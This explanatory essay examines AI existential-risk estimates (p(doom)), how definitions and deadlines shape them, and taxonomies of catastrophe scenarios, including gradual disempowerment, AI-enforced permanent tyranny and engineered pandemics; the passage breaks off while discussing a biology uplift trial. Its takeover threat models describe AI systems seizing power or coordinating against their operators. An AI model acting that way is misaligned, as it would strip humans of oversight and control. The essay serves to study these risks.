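# The range of possible catastrophes from advanced AI, and whether their probabilities can be estimated

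## What counts as an existential outcome, and what does a probability of one mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The debate about it goes back to online forums of the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, and was long confined to specialists. Many participants now estimate the probability, and their estimates differ widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers any figure a wild guess but thinks the event is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology, and partly because they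 are considering different events, different periods, or different assumptions about what happens first.

These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading developers, resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon in a reply. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and, speaking for himself, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more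 capable than any human. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he rated the risk from existing models as "low", so his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire then put the figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, asking whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes him as answering, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", and also saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he still called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

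In The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026), Derbyshire also asked Hinton how it could happen. He at first thought the question not worth speculating about, because a system much smarter than people would have so many ways of doing it. When pressed, he said that such a system could cause complete chaos just by talking to people, and that it could design biological and computer viruses or carry out devastating cyberattacks. These routes have little in common, since a biological virus kills directly and talk does harm through what people then do to one another. Hinton's 10% therefore combines a judgement that a much more capable system would find some way "if it wanted to" with doubt about whether engineers can build one that does not want to. It cannot be a total of separately estimated scenarios.

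### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Hubinger and Hinton at least named the same event, the death of everyone, but the word "existential" covers more than that. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes both "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Are existential risks just about humanity* cites a shorter definition from a book by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such a catastrophe.

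Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, classifies existential outcomes by what humanity permanently loses. The three types are extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a collapse in which a disaster ruins the environment so thoroughly that the survivors and all their descendants remain foragers. His example of a dystopia was "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives.

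In what follows, "existential outcome" covers all of these, and "catastrophe" on its own means a very large harm from which humanity may recover. Ord uses the phrase "existential catastrophe", but separate terms help distinguish two kinds of outcome that public discussion often confuses. There is no agreed minimum size for a catastrophe. One author may start counting at a million deaths and another much higher, so a probability of catastrophe is of little use unless its threshold is stated.

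*Existential risk is badly named* objects that the word "existential" suggests only a threat to existence, so listeners will think of extinction. It proposes speaking of extinction risks and stagnation risks separately, partly because most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, while the priority of the other risks is more debatable.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion of "potential" amounts to, and surveys rival definitions. They differ on whether to judge an event *ex post*, by how the future turns out, or *ex ante*, by what one could expect at the time. They also differ on whether what is lost should be potential or expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a world dictatorship takes power with a 95% chance of lasting forever, but falls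 after forty years. Judged by expected value at the moment of the takeover, humanity suffered an existential catastrophe and was then extremely lucky, whereas judged by how things turned out, it suffered forty bad years. Two forecasters who disagree about this case could assign different probabilities to "existential catastrophe" while agreeing about every event in the coming century.

### Severity and permanence

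Two cases show how far Ord's classification differs from an ordinary ranking of disasters. In the first, a plague kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. Institutions survive or recover, and some generations later the world is as populous and free as before. In the second, a single government takes control of the whole world with almost no bloodshed. It watches everyone and has no foreign rivals, and no one living under it can ever organise a change. Ord's classification counts this second case, but not the plague, as existential because it is a lock-in, an order that the people living under it can no longer change.

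Whether an outcome is existential depends on whether anyone can undo it, not just on how much harm it does. The plague would be among the worst events in history, but it is not an existential outcome. The tyranny is one, even though it kills few people. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse that can be reversed counts only as a global catastrophe.

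Permanence is given so much weight because of the number of people who might still live. In the interview with Fitch, Ord points out that a typical species lasts about a million years, and that extinction would cut off what thousands of generations could have achieved. A reader who gives less weight to people not yet born may well think the plague worse than the tyranny. This view is consistent with the definition, which only sorts outcomes by whether the future stays open. People disagree about the moral question of how much an open future is worth against 800 million deaths.

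Permanence is also harder to establish than a death toll, because no observer can see that a regime will never fall. A forecast of unrecoverable dystopia therefore always includes a forecast about whether recovery is possible. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* stresses that existential risks can also be slow-moving, and gives climate change as an example. Ord's main worry there is that actions now could commit humanity to a disaster later, rather than that the end will come within this century. In such cases, humanity could lose the chance to recover decades before most people noticed anything wrong.

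### What people mean by p(doom)

A person's estimate of the probability of an AI disaster is informally called p(doom). The term began on internet forums and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Scribner defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but adds that people use the term for different events. Some mean human extinction. Others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Researchers call this loss of control disempowerment, in which people are alive but no longer decide what happens to their societies.

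Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the choice of outcome matters. In spring 2023 Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, spoke of a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over with many or most humans dead, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). He also gave about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A newspaper could have reported either figure as "Christiano's p(doom)", but the two are consistent because the second event includes the first and much else.

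Other estimates are for vaguer events. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase covers many outcomes, including some from which humanity would recover.

Conversely, a philosopher's definition can include futures that hardly anyone would call doom. In one such future, AI systems take over the rest of the reachable universe but leave humans the Solar System, in peace and comfort, for good. Compared with everything humanity could have become, this is a drastic and permanent loss, so on a strict reading of Bostrom's second branch it is an existential outcome. But most people compare the future with their present lives, and by that standard they would have lost nothing. Someone who counts this future as doom will report a higher probability of doom than someone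 who doesn't, even if they agree completely about what AI will do.

### Frequencies and credences

Even if people agreed on what counts as an existential outcome, they would still need to settle what a "10%" chance of it means. In everyday use, a probability often stands for a frequency. If engineers test a thousand components and ten fail, the failure rate is about 1%, and anyone can repeat the test. Ord told Fitch that pinning down a 1% chance by experiment might take at least a thousand opportunities and at least ten occurrences. We have no such data on humanity's destruction, and humanity could not survive the trials needed to collect it. That leaves what Ord calls "evidential probabilities", which rest on the best available evidence, some inductive reasoning and some forward thinking. He concedes that these are a less certain kind of conjecture.

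A probability of this sort is usually called a credence, which is a degree of belief rather than a count. A person whose credence in extinction is 10% regards it as about as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten balls. Two people can hold different credences on the same evidence without either making an arithmetic error. One person can even report two, as Hinton did in 2024 when he gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10 to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Scribner reports that on CNN in August 2026, Hinton described anyone who offers such estimates as "really just making a wild guess".

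Axios observes that researchers can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but the public hears a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Hinton made a similar comparison in a later interview with the Guardian, reported by the Bengali-language daily Ajker Patrika (2026), saying that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. He explained that the number is meant to convey that the risk is serious, although its exact size is unknown.

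The bus comparison is sound advice about the decision, because a passenger who thinks a crash is 10% likely has the same reason to stay off whether the figure comes from accident statistics or from how the brakes look. But the comparison is misleading about the evidence. A crash rate based on millions of journeys hardly changes when one more bus arrives safely, while a single good argument may double or halve a probability someone assigned knowing almost nothing. People also disagree about whether a probability of that kind tells anyone else much about the world.

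### Conditions and deadlines

A probability can also be conditional, meaning that it assumes something else happens first. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". His statement does not include a probability that anyone will build such a system. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) separately quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

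A small example shows what an unconditional figure can hide. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2036, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone by then if somebody does. Ben gives 20% to the first and 50% to the second. Both ignore the possibility that weaker AI kills everyone. Then

Anna: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Ben: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Anna and Ben will each tell a journalist "10%", but for different reasons. Ben thinks the technology is far more dangerous than Anna does, and he expects it to arrive later or not at all. If a company announced a working superintelligence well before the deadline, and neither of them changed their view of its dangers, Anna's figure would rise to 20% and Ben's to 50%.

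Deadlines are just as easy to lose. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which leaves a little over four years if the decade runs to the end of 2030. Hubinger's "within the next decade" leaves ten. The Los Angeles Times has Hubinger's wording in the body of its article, yet its summary speaks of a more than 10% chance "this decade". The slip is larger than it looks. If the danger were spread evenly over the years, a 10% risk over ten years would amount to between 4 and 5% by the end of 2030. (It is probably not spread evenly, since Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, and on that view the early years carry even less of it.)

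A forecast with a deadline also needs to specify the event. Hinton said on Newsnight that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now "perhaps 10 years, perhaps less". Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) presents this as a shorter timeline for extinction, but the quoted words do not name the event and could equally refer to the arrival of AI smarter than people. The ambiguity is worse for slow outcomes, because the deadline could apply to the point of no return or to the deaths that follow it.

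Every figure therefore needs an outcome, a deadline and a condition. Few of the well-known ones come with all of them.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 (Nolan) | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | none reported |
| Hinton, 2026 (NDTV Profit) | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade, from the interviewer's question | none reported |
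| Amodei, 2025 (Axios) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | none reported |
| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% | humanity irreversibly damages its future | ten years after powerful AI | somebody builds powerful AI |

The blanks in the last column matter most to anyone who wants to act on the figures. Hubinger may have assumed that companies will continue much as they do now, or he may have allowed for government intervention. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. A forecaster who expects such measures to succeed could give a low probability of extinction even if they believe an unrestrained race would very likely cause it.

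## What range of outcomes have researchers described?

A probability such as Hubinger's 10% describes an end state but not how AI would bring it about. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the debate of September 2026, wrote that he needs to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Some experts suspect that the scenarios are hard to convey because they are weak. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the same reporters that the arguments "just don't really hold water" and that AI companies find them useful for recruiting.

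A scenario describes a chain of events that ends in a stated outcome. Critics can dispute one step without rejecting the rest, which they cannot do with a percentage alone. Researchers have published enough scenarios for others to start collecting and sorting them.

### The AIxrisks review

In 2026 a review called AIxrisks collected published scenarios of AI catastrophe. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of an AI catastrophe"), the reviewers screened 3,184 documents and kept 58. Each had to describe at least one complete path to extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an entrenched dystopia, the three types of outcome in Ord's classification. The reviewers extracted 95 scenarios from these works and grouped them into eight families under three headings.

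Fewer than 2% of the documents passed, mainly because the criterion was narrow. A paper that predicts mass unemployment, or reports that a chatbot lied in a test, does not qualify unless it also describes how this would lead to an irreversible outcome. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-authored the review and had earlier worked on a much broader collection. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) drew 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, and complained that the same word often describes different problems. Their database can include a risk without an explanation of how it would end civilisation.

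The first heading in AIxrisks covers four families of scenarios in which AI gradually takes control of the future. In three of them, AI seizes power, either as one uncontrolled system, several independent systems or a coordinated group. In the fourth, people hand over authority bit by bit until they have lost control.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the fairly standard reasoning behind the seizure families. The argument is that people will build agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. Developers will nevertheless build or select highly competent agents, which will gain the power to reach their goals. AI systems will then control most of the future and direct it against the long-run interests of humans. The three families depend to different degrees on the step about power.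 A single system can take over only if it outgrows every rival, including other AI systems, before anyone stops it. Several competing systems need no such lead, since people could lose out in the competition without any one system winning. A coordinated group needs its members to cooperate with each other against their operators.

The second heading covers futures in which a few people hold the power. In one family of scenarios, a totalitarian regime relies on AI, and in the other, economic inequality deepens as AI pushes people out of work. Very unequal societies have often become less unequal later, so inequality seems to belong in a list of existential outcomes only if the owners of AI reach a position from which nobody could ever again outvote, outbid or threaten them.

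In the third category, AI gives people more power to destroy, through inventions with fatal consequences or automated war. Most of the ways AI could cause deaths on a global scale fall into these categories or involve a violent takeover.

RBC-Ukraine also reports the number of scenarios under each heading, but at least one of the counts is wrong. It gives 60 for the first, one for the second and three for the third, which accounts for only 64 of the 95 scenarios. The second count is impossible, because that heading contains two families and each family needs at least one scenario. The families it describes do add up to eight, so that description is probably sound.

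Even if the breakdown were correct, the number of scenarios in a family would not show how probable that family is, as AIxrisks itself warns. If one writer imagines an AI that takes over by hacking banks and another imagines one that does it by bribing officials, a reviewer records two scenarios. If a single writer had covered both in one story without specifying the method, the reviewer would have recorded one, though the danger would be the same. Each added detail also makes a story less probable, while making it more distinct from similar stories and so more likely to be counted separately.

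The counts also depend on who writes scenarios and where they publish. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, describes a project with the same aim, in which MIT FutureTech is a partner. The project is a systematic review of "threat models", meaning accounts of the causal steps from AI to an existential catastrophe. Its organisers took their first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, then asked experts what was missing. AIxrisks is probably a later stage of this project. If so, a large share of takeover scenarios would be unsurprising, because contributors to the Alignment Forum study takeover for a living and political scientists who study dictatorships rarely post there.

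The paper does not claim that its list is complete. It is meant to help experts judge each stage of a family separately and look for early signs that events are moving through those stages. This use is more modest than forecasting and suits the material better.

### One case under several schemes

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only futures in which all or almost all humans die. They stress that none of these futures is inevitable. They say they publish the examples because large institutions need some public support before they can act, and concrete possibilities may help create it. The narrow scope suits that purpose because almost everyone already agrees that human extinction would be bad, but it excludes dystopias and losses of control that people survive.

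*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey, 2025) covers harms ranging from present ones to existential threats and groups them by cause. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. In misalignment, AI systems pursue outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever their developers intended. Systemic risks arise when AI becomes part of complicated social systems and gradually weakens people's ability to direct them.

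Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had previously developed a taxonomy that sorts risks by accountability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists its six types: diffusion of responsibility, AI whose effects are "bigger than expected", AI whose effects are "worse than expected", willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization. Diffusion of responsibility means that so many people contributed to a system that none of them is held accountable for it. In cases of willful indifference, a company knows about the harm but continues because the product makes money.

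*Dimensional Characterization* replaces a single set of categories with seven dimensions and profiles each risk on all of them. Intent is whether the harm is deliberate or accidental, entity is whether humans or AI systems cause it, and polarity is whether one dominant actor or many are involved. The other four, competency, linearity, reach and order, concern how capable the system is and how the harm spreads. The paper then traces each risk's pathway step by step from the initial hazard to the final harm. Readers can use the profiles to notice that two risks from different categories share a feature and might respond to the same remedy, and use the pathways to see where to apply it.

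Two more schemes classify outcomes by how they come about. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risk, in which a single event such as a takeover by superintelligence ends or cripples civilisation, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions, such as false information, weaken society until it can no longer recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and also separates outcomes reached through a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those reached without one.

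An invented case shows how much the choice of scheme matters. The government of a powerful country puts AI systems in charge of policing, welfare and taxes because they are cheaper than officials and make fewer mistakes. Other governments copy it and connect their systems to the original. Thirty years later, hardly any official can explain a decision, let alone overrule one. A president then uses the connected systems to cancel elections at home and abroad, and to arrest the organisers of each protest before it starts. Nobody can ever remove the regime, though very few people have died.

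| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Where the case belongs |
|---|---|---|
| AIxrisks review | who gains control, and how | AI-backed totalitarian regime, after thirty years of gradual handover |
| Critch and Tsimerman | ways in which almost everyone dies | nowhere, because almost everyone survives |
| Critch and Russell | who is accountable | diffusion of responsibility at first, state weaponization at the end |
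| Grey | cause | systemic risk at first, misuse at the end |
| *Dimensional Characterization* | a profile on seven dimensions | accidental at first and deliberate later; many actors, then one |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | one event or many | accumulative, unless the coup counts as the decisive event |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | endpoint, and whether a catastrophe came first | permanent disempowerment without a prior catastrophe |

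All of these placements are valid. But if a survey asks experts to divide their probability between "misuse" and "loss of control", two of them could picture this same future and classify it differently, and their answers would look like a disagreement about AI. Any ranking of outcomes by experts has the same problem. Describing each future on several dimensions partly avoids it, but the results are hard to add up because the same future then counts toward many totals.

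### Gradual disempowerment

The thirty quiet years in that example are a version of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over society without anyone seizing it. A list of disasters leaves such futures out, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* contains a simple formula that shows how much this could matter. Let C be a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe that involves AI, and let E be the event that any of the three existential endpoints comes about. Then

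P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The first term is the probability that both the catastrophe and an existential outcome occur. It equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. The second term is the probability of an existential outcome without the catastrophe. The paper's example is gradual permanent disempowerment.

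Suppose, using invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a probability of 20% and that humanity would avoid all the existential endpoints in nine out of ten such cases. The first term is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If the second term is 3%, the total is 5%, and a forecaster who considered only disasters would miss more than half of it. The paper also cautions that the first term can include cases where a catastrophe and an existential outcome both occur without one causing the other, so anyone who blames the catastrophe has to explain what it contributed.

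*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known account of the quiet route. It starts from the premise that the economy, the state and culture serve human interests at least partly because they cannot run without humans. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and they may stop if a ruler ignores them for too long. This gives ordinary people influence over institutions even where they have no legal power over them.

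AI could loosen that hold in stages:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at one kind of work after another, including management, research and administration.
2. Organisations replace people with them. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and an organisation that refuses loses ground to its competitors.
3. Wages make up a shrinking part of the economy. A strike no longer stops production, and governments draw more of their revenue from the owners of AI and less from the earnings of voters.
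4. Institutions have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content, because their own success no longer depends on it.
5. The changes reinforce one another. Companies with few human employees spend money to influence laws, the new laws make further replacement easier, and media written by AI shape what voters think of both.
6. Elections and property rights may continue on paper, but people can no longer use them to change the direction of events.

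The third and fourth steps have a partial precedent. Some governments that get most of their revenue from oil barely tax their citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes those governments less answerable to the public. But even an oil state needs people to work as soldiers, clerks and police officers, whereas in the scenario AI takes over those jobs too.

All of this could happen without any AI system being hostile or deceiving its operators. This is the main difference from the takeover scenarios, and it means that successful alignment might not be enough to prevent these outcomes. Owners who want to stay in business would still buy systems that replace workers, even if those systems faithfully do what their owners want.

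The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* describes a similar future, in which humans lose control by gradually integrating AI into the economy and politics. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms drove down the American stock market faster than anyone could supervise them. The comparison supports only part of the scenario. The crash shows that people delegate decisions to systems they cannot follow in real time, and that the combined result can be something none of them wanted. But prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, and regulators later added rules for halting trade. Gradual disempowerment would happen much more slowly, and it would have to be permanent to count as existential.

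*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's accumulative one for giving too little weight to how technological progress is embedded in social life. It calls this an unrealistic simplification and concludes that their forecasts are "rather unlikely". There is some historical support for this. Industrialisation left many workers with little bargaining power, but over the following century they won factory laws, unions and the vote. Institutions also adopt new technology slowly and unevenly, for reasons that have little to do with its capabilities. If people lost influence over decades and could see it happening, they would have a long time to react.

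Defenders of the scenario can answer that industrial workers won those concessions largely because the factories could not run without them, and that AI would remove this dependence. If they are right, the history is good evidence about the early stages, while companies and governments still need people, but poor evidence about the later ones. Slow adoption does not rule out the scenario either, since a delay helps only if people use the extra time to respond.

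The reply is a good one, but it isn't enough to establish the scenario. In the early stages people would still have votes, property and command of the armed forces. They could, for example, tax AI companies and give everyone a share, or reserve certain offices for humans by law. They would lose everything only if they left these powers unused in every major country until it was too late. The best reason to expect that is international competition, because a country that restrains itself may fall behind one that does not. The main disagreement is over how strong that pressure would be. Countries have sometimes made large sacrifices to keep control of things they cared about, but at other times they have abandoned their scruples because a rival was ahead.

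The weakest part of the gradual case is the claim that people's loss of influence would be permanent. It is easy to believe that people would have less say over an economy run mostly by machines, and this may already be true of some markets. The claim that they could never regain it is much stronger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanence as something that must be shown separately for any existential outcome, by explaining why the safeguards and any remaining chances of restoration would not be enough. In the gradual case, people would have to lose their remaining powers before they agreed to use them. The steps above make this possible but don't establish that it is probable.

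### A tyranny that nobody can remove

In the lock-in of a tyranny, a ller or small group uses AI to take power and keep it permanently, whereas gradual disempowerment may have no human winner. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies the worst possible outcomes of new technology, discusses several routes to lock-in in an overview of AI misuse. A state with superior AI might conquer its rivals. A movement might gain power by persuasion and then keep it through surveillance. Or a government might introduce security measures for a good reason and slowly extend them.

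Mission creep, the least dramatic of these and perhaps the easiest to picture, can turn measures that protect against one catastrophe into the means for another. Suppose that AI makes it much easier to design a dangerous virus. A government responds by monitoring laboratories, purchases and private messages, and most citizens approve. The system works, so nobody wants to switch it off. A later government also uses it to look for violent extremists, and a still later one uses it to monitor its opponents.

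The overview gives each scenario two ratings and an example story, which it describes as speculative. One rating is for how likely the scenario is, given a baseline picture of how AI develops, and the other is for the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, with 10 meaning certainty. Separate ratings are especially useful for tyranny. A national surveillance state is quite likely, since several countries are well on the way to one, but it may fall. A single regime over the whole world is far less likely but would be far harder to undo.

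The argument that a tyranny could become permanent starts from how past tyrannies ended. Watching a population used to take many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as a network of informers. They still could not read or hear everything. AI systems can read every message and follow every camera, at a cost that keeps falling.

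Regimes have also depended on police and soldiers who might refuse to enforce their rule. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig past a large force of police and soldiers, who did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An automated police force would not hold back unless somebody had designed it to. If machines also did most of the work, as in gradual disempowerment, a general strike would no longer threaten the regime.

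However, no tyranny has lasted forever, and most have not survived long after their founder's death. Rulers die and their heirs quarrel, insiders with access to the regime's machinery plot against each other, and foreign powers arm the opposition. Anyone who forecasts a permanent tyranny has to rule out all of these for longer than any state has existed.

If a regime has only a 1% chance of falling in any given year, and the years are independent, its chance of surviving a century is about 37% (0.99^100). Its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004% (0.99^1,000). To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to bring the yearly risk below 0.07%. AI would therefore have to remove nearly every cause of collapse and keep them all away, not just make tyranny much more stable than it used to be.

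People who take lock-in seriously reply that AI might remove the usual causes of a regime's collapse, because those causes stem from human beings. If AI systems keep carrying out a ruler's instructions after the ruler dies, heirs cannot fight over the succession. Operators can copy software, compare the copies and correct errors, so the instructions need not drift as a human tradition does. A regime with no foreign rivals would also face no threat from abroad. Past tyrannies are then a poor reference class (the set of cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate), because all of them depended on human cooperation and nearly all had neighbours.

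This reply works only if the AI systems stay obedient for centuries, through changes the regime's founder could not have foreseen. The tyrant needs a solution to the alignment problem, and a more durable one than a company needs for its next product. Without it, the regime's own machines may end up in control. The scenario would then belong to one of the takeover families instead of the family of human tyrannies, but the outcome would be no less existential. The historical objection is therefore a stronger argument that no human dictator would rule forever than that humanity would regain its freedom.

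## How could AI lead to deaths on a global scale?

A permanent tyranny could leave nearly everyone alive. Hubinger and Hinton were discussing the death of everyone, but AI might also cause disasters that kill millions or billions of people and leave survivors. Disasters that kill a million people, a billion people or everyone differ in more than the number of deaths, because each would have to overcome different defences.

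| Deaths in one disaster | Share of humanity | Precedent | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | about 0.01% | many wars, famines and epidemics | a disaster that one region or health system fails to contain |
| One billion | about 12% | none | a disaster on several continents that also cuts off food, water or medicine for months |
| Everyone | 100% | none | harm that reaches every group of people and leaves none able to recover |

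Familiar kinds of disaster can kill a million people. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. No single disaster has killed a billion people. The most plausible way for one to do so is by cutting off supplies of food and medicine, so that most victims die of hunger or untreated illness.

Extinction requires that no group survives. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease that infected everyone would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million to reduce the population from 8.2 billion to 5,000. If 1% of people never caught it, 82 million would survive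 however deadly it was.

The 800,000 survivors would be worse off than the population of a city that size, because they would be scattered. If they were spread evenly, there would be one in each town of 10,000, and most would not know how to farm or where to find anyone else. According to a RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could stay high even with enough survivors to rebuild. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, states that some cataclysms in the Earth's past might wipe out humans if they happened today.

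### Two studies of the routes

Vermeer wrote that RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their starting hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They worked out how AI might kill everyone using each of three dangers that people often consider existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change). They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

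This design makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario that kills seven billion people would not refute it, nor would one that only might end in extinction. So if the hypothesis is not refuted, that means nobody has yet demonstrated an extinction threat, not that extinction is improbable. The team did not set out to estimate a probability, and Vermeer doubts that such figures are much use to policymakers.

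*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 paper that separates disasters from quiet losses of control, starts with the barriers to extinction rather than the weapons that could cause it. It is a failure-mode analysis, in which an analyst follows a process towards disaster and asks at each step what could stop it. In the standard version, engineers score each failure for how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it, but the paper gives no such scores and no probability of extinction. Its barriers begin with developers, who may align the system properly or find the danger in tests. Operators may limit what the system can reach, regulators may forbid its use, and people may interrupt it once harm begins. If all these fail, survivors may still preserve enough to recover. A single barrier can prevent extinction if it acts on the right step in time.

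The paper calls for separate evidence of every step, not only of permanence. For the routes discussed here, the steps are five conditions. Someone or something must have the capability to do harm, access to the necessary materials, machines or authority, and a way to reach global scale. Defences must also fail and, for an existential outcome, so must recovery. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* said in 2025 that hardly anyone had described concrete steps from present systems to a catastrophic threat. There is now good evidence on some of the steps, but very little on the last two.

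### Engineered disease

An AI system could help someone start a pandemic by following their instructions, without malfunctioning. The user would still have to produce a dangerous pathogen and release it, and the outbreak would have to spread faster than health authorities could respond. The main worry about present AI is that it might help people produce the pathogen by supplying skills that used to take years of training. Researchers call this extra ability uplift, and measure it by comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet.

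*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was of a type not known to cause disease.

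Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI were more likely to succeed in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and generally got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

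So few people finished that the trial is less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but the trial could have missed a moderate one.

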